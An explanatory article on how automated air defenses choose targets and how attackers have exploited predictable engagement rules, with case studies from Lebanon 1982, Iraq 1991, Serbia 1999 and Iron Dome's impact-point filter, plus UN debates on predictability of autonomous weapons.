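# How attackers exploit the predictable engagement rules of automated air defenses

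## How an automated air defense chooses what to shoot at

An automated air defense is a network of radars, computers and launchers that detects incoming missiles, rockets, drones or aircraft and fires at some of them. Software handles most of the steps between detection and firing because a rocket launched from a few kilometers away lands in well under a minute, too soon for a crew to plot its path by hand. The software follows an engagement policy, which is the set of rules for what to shoot at, with which weapon and when. Officers and engineers settle most of these rules long before an attack.

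The rules matter because a defender can rarely shoot at everything. An interceptor, a missile or drone fired to destroy an incoming one, often costs much more than its target and takes longer to replace. Any policy therefore leaves some objects unchallenged, protects some places less than others, and holds some interceptors back for later. An attacker who knows these gaps can aim for them, and one who knows what the defense always shoots at can send decoys, cheap objects that look like weapons on radar, to run down the defender's stock of interceptors.

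Yet commanders want these systems to follow rules they can predict, and overseers want rules they can check. Military planners have worked for decades on how to meet both needs without revealing the gaps to the enemy. The same problem has since come up in police patrols and in AI agents that act on their own within written limits.

### One engagement from start to finish

A hypothetical battery guards a power station and a warehouse. It has three interceptors, each with an 80% chance of hitting its target. Four objects come into range.

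The radar detects objects by sending out pulses, and software sorts the echoes, keeping those that stand out from noise, weather, birds and the ground. A low threshold for keeping echoes clutters the screen with birds, but raising it too far may hide a small, slow drone.

A single echo gives little more than a position, so the software links echoes from successive sweeps into a track, which estimates an object's position and speed and includes a margin of error. Many trackers are based on the Kalman filter, a method from 1960. It predicts the object's next position, then combines that prediction with the next measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

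The software next classifies each track by comparing its speed, height, path and radar echo with those of known types. The system also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft can answer to identify themselves. One of the four objects answers correctly, so the software removes it from the list of possible targets. Mistakes at this step can kill friendly forces. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both airmen.

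The software predicts an impact point for each of the three remaining objects. Gravity and air resistance determine an unpowered rocket's path, so the software can compute roughly where it will land from a short stretch of track. One of the three is heading for an empty field. Some defenses, most famously Israel's Iron Dome, have an impact-point filter, a rule to ignore incoming objects on course for places where they will do little harm. The filter is much less useful against drones and cruise missiles because they can turn, so the software can only predict an area they might reach.

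That leaves one rocket bound for the power station and one for the warehouse. The software ranks them by threat, based on the value of what each would hit, the chance that it hits and the time left to stop it. Suppose the planners rated the harm from losing the power station at 10 and the warehouse at 1.

Allocation is the assignment of interceptors to incoming objects. If misses are independent of one another, the best use of the three interceptors is to fire two at the power-station rocket and one at the warehouse rocket. The first interceptor fired at the power-station rocket saves 8 on average, which is eight-tenths of 10. A second helps only if the first misses, so it saves another 1.6, and a third would save 0.32. The first interceptor fired at the warehouse rocket saves 0.8, so the third interceptor is better used there. The expected loss is 0.6, compared with 2.2 for the more obvious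 plan of firing one interceptor at each rocket and keeping the third.

If more rockets are coming tonight, the battery must also consider what the interceptor could save later. Firing at the warehouse rocket saves 0.8, so if the same interceptor would save more than that against the next wave, the battery should hold fire and leave the warehouse undefended. Every real policy includes a judgment about how much an interceptor is worth in reserve, even if nobody has written it down as a number.

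The launcher fires, and the radar or the interceptor's own sensor guides it in. The software then checks whether the track has ended, broken into pieces or carried on. If there is enough time, the battery can fire one interceptor, check the result, and fire another only after a miss. The chance that the power-station rocket gets through is still 4 in 100, the same as when the battery fires two at once, but the average number of interceptors used falls from 2 to 1.2. Fast attacks remove this saving because they leave too little time to check between shots.

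Software can perform all of these steps. In some modes the system fires only after an operator consents, and in others it fires unless the operator vetoes. Requiring consent can offer little protection when objects arrive seconds apart, because the operator sees only the tracks and labels the software has produced and has no time to check them. People have more influence beforehand, when they list the places to defend, assign values to them, close off zones where friendly aircraft fly, and set how many interceptors to use against each kind of threat. They also have some influence afterwards, when they review the logs. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, similarly describes human involvement in the use of force as a chain of people acting over a process that often starts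 long before the attack.

### Why commanders, lawyers and states want predictable rules

Commanders want an air defense to be predictable because pilots have to fly home through the defended zone, neighboring batteries should not all fire at the same rocket, and someone has to plan how long the interceptors will last. Spazian and colleagues go further and find that, in any arrangement, people can control a system only if they can adequately understand and predict it.

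They also warn that this is hard to achieve, because a system's predictability varies with the user's knowledge and the surroundings, so an engineer can't settle it with a single measurement. In a 2021 list of its publications, UNIDIR describes some failures of autonomous systems as both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. An air defense battery's behavior is less predictable than its rules. Even a rule as simple as "two interceptors for anything bound for the power station" operates on tracks and classifications, which can be wrong. The Tornado's crew died because the battery misclassified their aircraft.

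The legal case for predictability starts from the ban on indiscriminate attacks in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Under that law, "attack" includes violence in defense, so launching an interceptor can count. Someone needs to know roughly what a weapon will do to judge beforehand whether using it is lawful. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made this link and urged states to keep two provisions of a draft text together. One bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the other requires autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

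That draft came from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Language on predictability was removed and later restored during the last year of the group's mandate. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 18 version of the experts' working draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems, covered predictability without using the word. It required states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects, among other ways by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States also had to prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability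 and reliability was missing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The chair's draft included those terms by July.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records delegates debating wording at the final session, held from August 31 to September 4. Australia wanted "adequately" before the disputed terms, and the United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the text would set. Ukraine's delegate rejected the objections, saying that any responsible user of such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable, and called the paragraph "ordinary common sense". On the Thursday, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did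 not accept the terms as agreed legal language and offered a clarified version.

The report that the group adopted does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The report kept a milder requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. When presenting the report a week later, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on this requirement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

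In November 2026, the treaty's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the end of 2026, the CCW has no binding rule that an autonomous weapon must be predictable. The older ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies and covers some of what such a rule would cover.

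Such a rule would probably cover even a battery that only shoots down rockets, if the battery can pick its own targets. In a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair said that the group's description of these weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. But there is a reasonable case for applying looser rules to defenses. The ICRC itself sees much less danger to civilians in autonomous fire at objects that are military by nature, among which it lists missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argued that milder forms of human control might be enough for some defensive systems, and criticized attempts to impose a single standard on everything from a rocket defense to a weapon that searches for targets in a town.

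### Predictable to whom?

*Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability as one of several meanings of "transparency", along with explainability, interpretability, understandability and reliability. Asking who is supposed to predict the system's behavior clears up much of the confusion. An air defense has three audiences, and they need different things at different times.

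Before and during an engagement, the operator needs to know only roughly what the battery may do in the next minute. An operator who knows that the battery will never fire into a certain corridor or launch more than two interceptors at one object can keep friendly aircraft safe and spot a malfunction without knowing which rocket the software will target next.

A policy is auditable if an auditor, such as a military lawyer, an inspector or a court, can check before or after the fact that the crew and the software followed the stated rules. Spazian and colleagues write that reviewers checking afterward have to work out why the system behaved as it did, and whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated the effects. The British delegate in Geneva similarly described traceability as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. An auditor can usually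 wait, so a log can stay sealed for a year and still be useful.

The enemy needs an answer before the attack, and a specific one. Will the battery engage this object, on this path, tonight?

Nobody in Geneva was asking for the enemy to have that answer. The December draft referred to effects that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate, and Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the final report should oblige a state to share source code or training data. So the September cuts probably hurt the auditor more than the operator. An operator can manage with a weapon whose effects people can understand in advance, but an auditor needs records to reconstruct a decision afterwards, and "traceability" was the term that covered those records.

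Attackers can learn a battery's rules because hundreds or thousands of soldiers are taught them in training, and some of them talk. Interceptor launches are also easy to see, so attackers can observe what the battery fires at.

### How an enemy learns the rules

Publications are the easiest source of information about a defense's rules. Armies print doctrine, manufacturers advertise what their systems can do, ministers boast about them, and legislatures publish budgets. An enemy can often learn from these that a rule exists, such as one to ignore harmless rockets, but not where its limits are.

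Observers can learn some of the rest by watching engagements, since the launches are visible in the sky and bystanders film them. If the made-up battery fires two interceptors at each rocket bound for the power station and one at each rocket bound for the warehouse, an observer learns something about how the defender values the two. This evidence is limited because it is hard to tell from outside why a rocket landed untouched. The software may have filtered it out, the interceptor may have missed, the radar may have lost the track, or the battery may have run out of interceptors.

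Attackers can get around that ambiguity by probing. They send something to provoke a response and record what happens, rather than waiting for an informative engagement. This gives them the advantages of an experiment over observation, but it uses resources and shows the defender what they want to learn. A defender who notices can change the rule or respond misleadingly.

Captured equipment can reveal things that observation cannot. In December 1969, Israeli helicopters carried off an entire Soviet-made P-12 radar from the Egyptian coast. A modern battery also holds software, which may contain the engagement rules. It will not contain the list of defended places, the values, or the reserve that the crew entered that morning. Those settings can change faster than the hardware, which is one good reason to keep them separate from it.

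An enemy can also estimate how many interceptors the defender has left if it knows roughly how many the defender bought, how many the factory makes in a month and how many the defender has fired. The enemy learns little about the usual firing rules from this estimate, but can better predict when the defender will have to abandon them, because a battery down to its last interceptors cannot keep firing two at every target.

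### Exploitability and overload

When rockets get through, people tend to blame the rules. Sometimes they are right, and sometimes no rule would have helped. To tell these cases apart, suppose that the attacker knows the policy completely and chooses the attack that does the most harm. Then

**loss under a known policy = lowest loss any policy can guarantee + exploitability**

Overload is the harm that no policy could prevent with the resources available. Each possible policy has a worst attack, and the overload is the damage done by the least harmful of these worst attacks. Exploitability is the extra harm, beyond the overload, that the best-informed attacker can do against the policy actually in use, given the same resources.

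A small example shows both. An attacker has one missile and can fire it at either of two targets, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. The defender has one perfect interceptor, but its range is short, so the defender must place it beside one target before anyone knows where the attack is going.

If the interceptor always guards the larger target, the attacker hits the smaller one and the defender loses 1.

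Suppose the commander instead draws lots in secret every evening and guards the larger target with probability *p*. This is a randomized policy, which fixes the probabilities and leaves each action to a draw. The defender's average loss is 3(1 − *p*) if the missile is aimed at the larger target and *p* if it is aimed at the smaller one. The attacker knows *p* and chooses the target with the greater average loss, so the commander minimizes that loss by making the two equal, at *p* = 3/4. The average loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses, so the overload is 0.75. Under the fixed rule the loss is 1, so its exploitability is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

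Randomizing the defense helps only if the odds are well chosen and each draw stays secret. A commander who tosses a fair coin loses 1.5 on average, which is worse than under the fixed rule, because the attacker goes for the larger target and finds it undefended half the time. If the commander instead guards the larger target three nights in four, but a spy reports each evening's draw, the attacker always hits the unguarded target. The defender then loses 1 on three nights in four and 3 on the fourth, which again averages 1.5. The odds themselves can be public, and the theory of committing openly to such odds had a well-known trial in police patrols at Los Angeles airport.

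A commander might also object to judging the policies by their average loss. The worst possible night means a loss of 1 under the fixed rule but 3 under the lottery, and a good average is hard to offer as a defense after losing a power station. One reply is that if losing the larger target is intolerable, it should have been valued at more than 3. With targets worth *a* and *b*, where *a* is the larger, the fixed rule's exploitability is *b*²/(*a* + *b*). Raising the larger target's value from 3 to 30 lowers this figure from 0.25 to about 0.03, so the commander can guard that target every night with almost no increase in average loss. If both targets are worth 1, the figure rises to 0.5. Predictability therefore adds little to the average loss when one target is worth far more than the other, and adds the most when they are nearly equal and the defender still always guards the same one.

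Finally, if the attacker has a second missile, both fly at the larger target and the interceptor stops at most one. The defender loses 3 under the fixed rule, the lottery or any other policy. Overload rises from 0.75 to 3, and exploitability falls from 0.25 to zero. Someone who saw only the damage would conclude that the fixed rule had become three times worse, even though the choice of rule no longer affects the loss.

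Real defenses are too complicated for outsiders to compute these quantities exactly, and the usual public figure, leakage (the share of threatening objects that get through), combines them. Anyone who blames a rule for the damage has to name another rule that would have done better with the same interceptors, even if the attacker had known that rule too.

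## Decoys that drew out Syrian and Iraqi radars, and the Serbian choice to stay silent

Aircraft can usually detect an air defense radar's pulses from farther away than the radar can detect the aircraft, and an anti-radiation missile can follow those pulses back to the antenna. A battery that keeps its radar off is much harder to find, but most of its missiles are of little use until the radar is on, so every crew needs a rule for when to switch it on. Syrian crews in 1982 and Iraqi crews in 1991 readily switched on their radars when aircraft seemed to be approaching, and their enemies sent drones to make them do so. Serbian crews in 1999 mostly kept their radars off.

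Crews worked the batteries by drill, and officers decided where to park them and when to practice, with little role for software. An enemy could predict what they would do because they kept doing the same things.

### Lebanon, June 1982

In April 1981, Syria began moving missile batteries into the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. They included Soviet-made SA-6 missiles on tracked vehicles, and Israel had reason to fear them. In the first three days of the 1973 war, the Israeli air force lost 50 aircraft in about 1,220 sorties against dense Arab air defenses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002). At that rate, a pilot had about an even chance of losing an aircraft within 17 sorties.

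By 1982 the Israelis knew a good deal about how the Syrian crews behaved. *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), a study for the US Air Force's staff college, blames the Syrians for leaving mobile batteries dug in at the same sites for over a year, and for turning on their radars often and using more of them than they needed for practice. Small Israeli drones filmed the sites and recorded the signals. In the months before the war, Israel also used drones to trigger the radars and plot the batteries' positions, according to the Williams Foundation (2018), an Australian air power institute.

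Israel also accustomed its opponents to large exercises near the border, which it held for more than a year. Clary writes that Syrian and Palestinian forces reacted to the first five and then stopped reacting. When the invasion of Lebanon began on June 6, it looked to them like the ninth exercise.

Information like this can become outdated overnight. In *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, a chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century*, David Ivry recalls that when he commanded the Israeli air force, he asked for a day's delay because he had heard that the Syrian layout was about to change. That night Syria moved in more SA-6s from the Golan Heights. Israeli drones spotted them, and Ivry added them to the target list.

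The attack came at 2 p.m. on June 9. Ivry explains that Syria immediately ordered its own fighters to land so that the batteries could fire at anything in the air without identifying it first. This was a sensible way to avoid shooting down friendly pilots, but it also gave the crews less reason to examine a target closely.

In Clary's reconstruction, the Israelis first sent slow drones of a type the Syrians had ignored for a year, then faster decoys that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. The Syrian crews switched on their radars and launched most of their available missiles at them. While the crews reloaded, the Israelis jammed the radars, shelled the sites and fired anti-radiation missiles, then bombed what was left. The decoys used up missiles, as Russian decoy drones do over Ukraine, but they also got the radars to transmit. Some crews eventually turned their radars off, but too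 late to help, because the Israelis already knew where the radars were.

About 20 minutes into the attack, Syria sent its fighters back up. They flew the same route in formations a few minutes apart, and Israeli fighters waited for them at the most convenient points.

Accounts of the damage differ:

| Source | Syrian batteries | Syrian aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Clary | 17 of 19 destroyed, in 10 minutes | 23 in the first battle, 85 by the end of the operation |
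| Air & Space Forces Magazine | All 19 destroyed, within two hours | About 26 in the first half hour, 82 by the ceasefire (a heading gives 87) |
| Ivry | 13 destroyed and 6 "paralyzed" | 26 in 40 minutes |

The disagreement over batteries is partly about what counts as destroyed. Israel required two separate confirmations for each battery, and the six "paralyzed" ones had only one each, although none was still transmitting. Another chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century* puts Syrian aircraft losses at about 90 in three days of air combat, plus nine to ground fire. Western and Israeli accounts agree that Israel lost no aircraft in these air battles. Syria's state news agency claimed that 19 Israeli aircraft were shot down on June 9 alone, a figure that even Soviet officers doubted. Israel did lose a few aircraft elsewhere in the campaign, including an A-4 Skyhawk that Palestinian fighters hit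 with a shoulder-fired missile.

### How much of the 1982 result came from predictability

Israel had several other advantages that day. Ivry doubled the jamming, and the Israelis released twice as much chaff (reflective strips that clutter a radar screen) as their analysts thought necessary. They had better aircraft, and missiles that could hit a fighter from any direction, while Syrian pilots had to get behind their targets. They had also spent the nine years since 1973 combining intelligence, communications, training and weapons into what Ivry calls a system. In the CIA's *Military Lessons Learned by Israel and Syria From the War in Lebanon* (1984), US intelligence agencies attributed Israel's edge mainly to leadership, training and command. They added that the Syrians blamed their Soviet weapons rather than how they had used them.

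These advantages probably explain most of the result of the air battle. Syrian pilots relied on ground controllers for directions, and Israel jammed their radios. Varying their routes would have made the ambushes harder to set, but it would not have helped pilots who could hear no instructions and carried worse missiles.

Staying in place probably hurt the Syrian batteries more than switching on their radars did, because drones could film a parked battery whether or not it was transmitting. But some evidence suggests that moving and hiding would not have saved them either. Two weeks later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Syria brought new batteries into Lebanon, and these moved into villages to hide. They shot down an Israeli F-4 Phantom in an ambush that included a missile fired from inside Syria. Israeli drones still tracked them, and Ivry believed that the strike he ordered hit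 three of the four.

Under the less predictable policy, Syria's four batteries shot down one aircraft, whereas the 19 batteries on June 9 had shot down none, but Syria still lost most of the four. This suggests much of the damage in 1982 came from overload that Syria could not have avoided, and Syrian habits mainly made the damage faster and easier to inflict. However, four batteries are a small sample, and the Israeli air force had few other air defenses left to suppress when it attacked them.

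The Syrians' habits broke their own rules. Soviet doctrine of the time told crews to move mobile batteries regularly, lay ambushes and build dummy sites. An enemy who had read only the manuals would have expected a much harder target than the one the drones filmed.

The published explanations also warrant some caution. Clary had only open sources and gives much of the credit to the E-2C, a radar aircraft that guided Israeli fighters. Ivry later wrote that Israel had deliberately publicized the E-2C's success as a cover story for other activity, and that the aircraft, built to operate over the sea, had many difficulties over land. Israel had a motive for hiding how it won. At a briefing that same evening, Ivry heard criticism that using these methods in a limited war would let opponents prepare for them in a bigger one.

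### Iraq, January 1991

Nine years later, the United States used decoys in much the same way. The US Air Force acquired 44 target drones, built to imitate aircraft for Navy gunnery practice, and converted them into decoys, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Northrop BQM-74C*. It secretly flew them to Saudi Arabia with crews from a cruise missile unit that it was disbanding under an arms control treaty, as Arms Control Wonk's *Scathe Mean in Desert Storm* (2015) recounts. The planners were counting on the crews defending Baghdad to turn on their radars for anything that looked like a raid.

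On the first night of the war, January 17, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles struck first and the drones followed. Two hobbyist histories, dstorm.eu and Naval Gazing (2020), both give 37 launches. Dstorm.eu adds that the plan was for 38, and that Iraqi fighters intercepted one group of three. The others went on to their targets and circled Baghdad. Iraqi radars searched for them, and coalition aircraft fired anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Van Geffen (2021) describes how the confusion the drones created also helped the F-4G Wild Weasels, which specialized in hunting radars.

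Within days, Iraqi crews had changed their rule. They fired their missiles with the radar off when coalition aircraft were near, according to an *Aviation Week* report that Arms Control Wonk quotes. This protected the radars, but a radar-guided missile fired without guidance hits an aircraft only by luck. The coalition lost roughly 40 fixed-wing aircraft in combat over six weeks, many of them to guns and heat-seeking missiles, which don't need radar.

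The museum credits the decoys with significantly reducing coalition losses, which may be true, but nobody has published a reliable count of the radars they drew out. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Planning and Command and Control* (1993), part of the study the US Air Force commissioned after the war, notes that its researchers had no access to Iraqi records.

The decoys were also a small part of a very large attack, with 2,759 coalition sorties on the opening day by Van Geffen's count. Stealth aircraft had opened gaps in the radar network before the other strike aircraft arrived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Electronic Storm*. In a U.S. Naval Institute article, Major General John Corder, who directed air operations, described a plan that combined decoys with jamming, anti-radiation missiles and precision weapons. Iraq's 58 missile batteries gave the country's main targets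 only thin cover, as From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* points out. Even without the drones, Iraq would almost certainly have lost control of its airspace, but the drones probably saved some coalition aircraft on the first nights, when the defenses were strongest.

### Serbia, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from March 24, 1999, to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. It knew the equipment well, since the main Serbian missiles were SA-3s and SA-6s, Soviet types that Syria and Iraq had also used. Many in NATO expected the Serbian crews to fight as the Iraqis had and lose their radars early. But Serbian officers had also studied the 1991 Gulf War, and their crews kept the radars off most of the time, transmitted only briefly, and moved often.

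On March 27, an SA-3 battery under Zoltán Dani shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft. By most accounts, NATO had made itself predictable by sending the F-117s along similar routes. Another SA-3 shot down an F-16 on May 2. These were the only crewed aircraft NATO lost to enemy fire in about 38,000 sorties, although the Serbs launched hundreds of missiles. NATO's loss rate was one aircraft in 19,000 sorties, compared with one in 24 for Israel in the first days of the 1973 war.

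Radar silence kept many Serbian batteries from being destroyed. NATO could confirm destroying only about three of some 25 SA-6 batteries. By its own count, it did much better against the older SA-2s and SA-3s, which take longer to move. Mobility therefore deserves some of the credit usually given to radar discipline.

The surviving batteries also made the bombing harder. NATO had to keep sending jamming and radar-hunting aircraft along with its bombers until the end of the war, and for most of the war it kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet. From that height, pilots had trouble finding Serbian vehicles in Kosovo and telling them apart from civilian traffic. NATO flew high partly because of the silent batteries, but at least as much because of guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which work without radar.

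An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff in staying silent. Suppose a battery that transmits every night shoots down one aircraft a night on average, and the enemy has a 50% chance of destroying it by morning. It can expect to shoot down two aircraft before it is lost. A quieter battery also averages one aircraft on each night it transmits, but it transmits on only one night in ten, chosen at random. Because the enemy is less ready for it, the risk on those nights is only 20%, and over 80 nights it shoots down about four aircraft. The quieter battery does better over the whole war, but after two nights it has shot down only 0.2 aircraft on average, compared with 1.5 for the other. On nine nights in ten, the bombers meet no resistance from it.

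A commander who expects a long war, or who cares more about keeping an air defense than about protecting any particular bridge, may accept that trade. The Serbian force did far worse than the one in the example, shooting down two aircraft in 78 days. Silence was only part of the reason, since the missiles were old and NATO jammed them heavily. Iraqi crews who readily switched on their radars had not stopped the bombing either. NATO hit bridges, refineries and the power grid, and in June Yugoslavia accepted NATO's terms with most of its SA-6s still intact.

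## Gaza rockets and Iron Dome's impact-point filter

Israel's Iron Dome holds fire to save interceptors, whereas Serbian crews did so to protect their batteries. Iron Dome has defended Israeli towns since early 2011, mostly against unguided rockets from Gaza, where the main armed groups are Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its software does not launch interceptors at most of those rockets, and Israel has said so publicly for more than a decade.

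The impact-point filter determines which rockets Iron Dome tries to intercept. Because no track is exact, the software predicts a landing area for each rocket rather than a single point. It compares that area with a map of protected places, and the battery fires only if the two overlap. The protected places are generally population centers and other strategically important sites, according to *Israel's Iron Dome Anti-Rocket System* (Sharp, 2014), a briefing for the US Congress. The army can move batteries when rockets begin to threaten new areas.

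A wide margin around each town causes the software to waste interceptors on rockets that would have hit a field, while a narrow one lets some dangerous rockets through. Armstrong's mathematical model in *Modeling short-range ballistic missile defense and Israel's Iron Dome system* accounts for these errors, the rockets' poor accuracy, and the difficulty militants have in assembling large salvos.

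### What the filter saves, and why Israel advertised it

Suppose 100 rockets are fired in one salvo, 30 of them headed for homes, and the batteries have 40 interceptors that never miss. With the filter, the batteries stop all 30 and have 10 interceptors left. Without it, they would fire at the first 40 rockets to arrive, stopping only about 12 of the 30, and the other 18 or so would hit homes.

If the attackers improve their aim so that 80 of the 100 rockets threaten people, the batteries stop 40 and the other 40 go unopposed. The filter still helps a little, since 40 interceptors fired without it would stop only about 32 dangerous rockets.

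If a share *q* of the rockets is threatening, the filter makes a stock of interceptors last 1/*q* times as long as it would if the defense shot at everything. At 30%, the 40 interceptors last as long as 133 would without the filter. At 80% they last as long as 50, and if every rocket were on target the filter would save none. Attackers who can't improve their aim can put just as many rockets over homes by firing more, since 267 rockets at 30% put about 80 over homes, as many as 100 rockets at 80%.

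Iron Dome's impact-point filter saved at least 875 interceptors during eight days of fighting in November 2012. Gaza's armed groups fired 1,506 rockets, according to the Israel Defense Forces' *Operation Pillar of Defense*. Of these, 152 failed, 875 landed in open ground, Iron Dome intercepted 421, and 58 hit populated areas. So 479 of the 1,354 rockets that reached Israel, or 35%, were threatening. At $40,000 to $50,000 per interceptor, the price given in The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas campaign results in more US money for Israel's Iron Dome system*, the filter saved at least $35 million to $44 million. A basic Gaza-made rocket cost perhaps $500 to $600, according to estimates cited in The War Zone's *Continuous Mass Rocket Attacks Pose New Challenges For Israel's Iron Dome System* (2021).

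At these prices, the filter was the obvious answer to critics who called Iron Dome a waste of money. Globes' *Eight facts about Iron Dome* credits it with saving "an enormous amount of money", and the Jerusalem Post article explained it just as Congress was preparing to pay for more interceptors. By September 2014 the United States had put about $929 million into the system, by Sharp's count. Rafael, Iron Dome's maker, also wanted to win foreign customers, and it advertises a 90% success rate, according to DW.

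The filter also lets officials report a higher interception rate by counting only the threatening rockets. In 2012 Iron Dome stopped 31% of all the rockets that reached Israel and 88% of the threatening ones. The higher figure is the fairer measure of the batteries' performance, as long as the software and the army correctly identify which rockets are threatening.

Israel has been much more careful with other facts. It does not disclose how many interceptors it has, Globes notes, and in November 2023, a month into the war in Gaza, the army also refused to give its interception rate. The Jerusalem Post reported that the army wanted to keep information from its enemies, but the same article described the impact-point filter. Ynetnews reported that Iran was helping Hamas and the Lebanese group Hezbollah learn unusually fast.

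### The record before October 2023

In The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*, Michael Armstrong, who built the model and teaches operations research at Brock University, put the share of Gaza's rockets that were on course to hit something at 24% for 2014, 36% for May 2021 and 40% for August 2022. By the arithmetic above, the filter let Israel's interceptors cover about four times as many rockets in 2014, but only two and a half times as many in 2022.

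| Round | Rockets fired | Threatening, of those that reached Israel | Threatening rockets stopped, by Israeli claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 1,506 | 35% | 84–88% |
| Summer 2014 | 4,500–5,000, with mortar shells | 24% | 83–92% |
| May 2021 | About 4,400, with mortar shells | 36% | About 90% |
| August 2022 | About 1,175 | 40% | 97% |

Rocket fire became more accurate, but the claimed interception rate also rose. In August 2022, when Islamic Jihad fought without Hamas, 975 rockets reached Israel and only 12 hit populated areas, according to Armstrong's reading of the army's figures.

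Hamas responded by concentrating its fire. In May 2019, Gaza's armed groups launched 690 rockets in about two days, and 35 reached populated areas, according to Daily Alert's *Scorecard on Israel's Iron Dome Missile Defense System* (2019). On the Sunday evening, they fired at least 117 at the city of Ashdod within an hour. One got through and killed a man. A month later, Hamas claimed in a video that it had found a way to overcome Iron Dome by "massive launches toward a single target", according to the translation in The Times of Israel's *In video, Hamas boasts it 'found a way to overcome Iron Dome'* (2019).

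Israel replied that the tactic had failed. Gross, in *Hamas Boasts It Overcame Israel's Iron Dome Missile Defenses*, reported an 86% success rate for the whole round, similar to earlier rounds. Israel's defense ministry had originally hoped for 70%. Gross was less categorical when talking to JTA, saying that one rocket getting through out of 117 could count as overwhelming the system, since it killed someone, or as a 99.1% success. The 99.1% figure is a little generous, because some of the 117 would presumably have missed the city anyway. If the 35 hits in that round were 14% of the threatening rockets, about 250 of the 690 rockets were threatening. At the same ratio, about 42 of the 117 rockets fired at Ashdod were threatening, and the batteries stopped about 98% of them.

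StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Overwhelmed* (2019) describes the same round of fighting as the first deliberate attempt to exploit a known weakness, and cites as evidence that 14% of threatening rockets got through. That figure is just the remainder from the army's 86% interception rate. It also wasn't the first attempt, since StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Spoils The Hamas Surprise Attack* (2012) had already described Palestinian groups trying to fire many rockets at a few cities at once.

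The barrages grew denser in May 2021. Hamas claimed to have fired 137 rockets at Ashkelon in five minutes, which would be about 14 times the rate at Ashdod. Local reports collected by Airwars listed eight direct hits and two women killed in Ashkelon that day. For the whole round of fighting, *Israel, Hamas Exchange Missile Fires*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 3,000 rockets, half of them threatening, and a claimed interception rate of 95%. Armstrong's figures cover more rockets and are more consistent with each other. They show that about 20% of the rockets fell short, 36% of the rest were threatening, and 2.8% of all those fired hit populated areas, which implies an interception rate of about 90%.

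In early May 2023, rockets got through because of a technical fault. The air force said it fixed the problem at once and then stopped 90.5%, according to Ynetnews' *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage*. The army claimed about 95% for a five-day round of fighting that began the following week.

### Doubts about the official rates

All of these rates come from the Israeli authorities or the manufacturer, and outsiders can't check them. Armstrong noticed that two army briefings in the same week of August 2022 gave different success rates for earlier conflicts. On Sunday the army reported 75% for 2012 and 80% for 2014, and on Tuesday it reported 86% and 89%. He writes in The National Interest that the Sunday figures may have been wrong, may have covered only one battalion, or may have been the real numbers, released by accident. The army also has a reason to exaggerate,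 since it wants the people firing rockets to think the interceptors are excellent.

The number of hits is also uncertain. For 2012, the army reported that 58 rockets hit urban areas, but Israeli police reported 109. Using the police figure lowers the interception rate from 88% to 79%.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied videos of interceptions and concluded in 2014 that Iron Dome was destroying fewer than 5% of its targets. Richard Lloyd, a weapons engineer, estimated 30% to 40% by a similar method. Both thought many apparent interceptions had left the warhead intact. Defenders of the system answered that the army had much better footage than the amateurs did.

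Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on video. Shelters and sirens protect people but not buildings, so if damage per rocket falls, interceptors are the most likely reason. In the Gaza war of 2008–09, before Iron Dome, Israelis filed about 2.4 damage claims for each rocket that reached Israel. They filed 2.9 in 2012 and 1.2 in 2014. The rockets had become somewhat heavier, which hides part of the improvement, but it is still hard to reconcile the 2012 figure with an 88% success rate, or the 2014 figure with a 5% rate. Armstrong thinks Israel probably overstated its success in 2012, though the true rate was still respectable.

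Part of the gap may come from how the interception rates are defined. IDF's *Largest Deployment of Aerial Defense Batteries Ever* (2023) refers to rockets intercepted "in the defended areas". If the official rates leave out rockets bound for towns that no battery could cover, they can be accurate and still overstate how well Israel as a whole was protected. This would have mattered most in 2012, when Israel had only five batteries.

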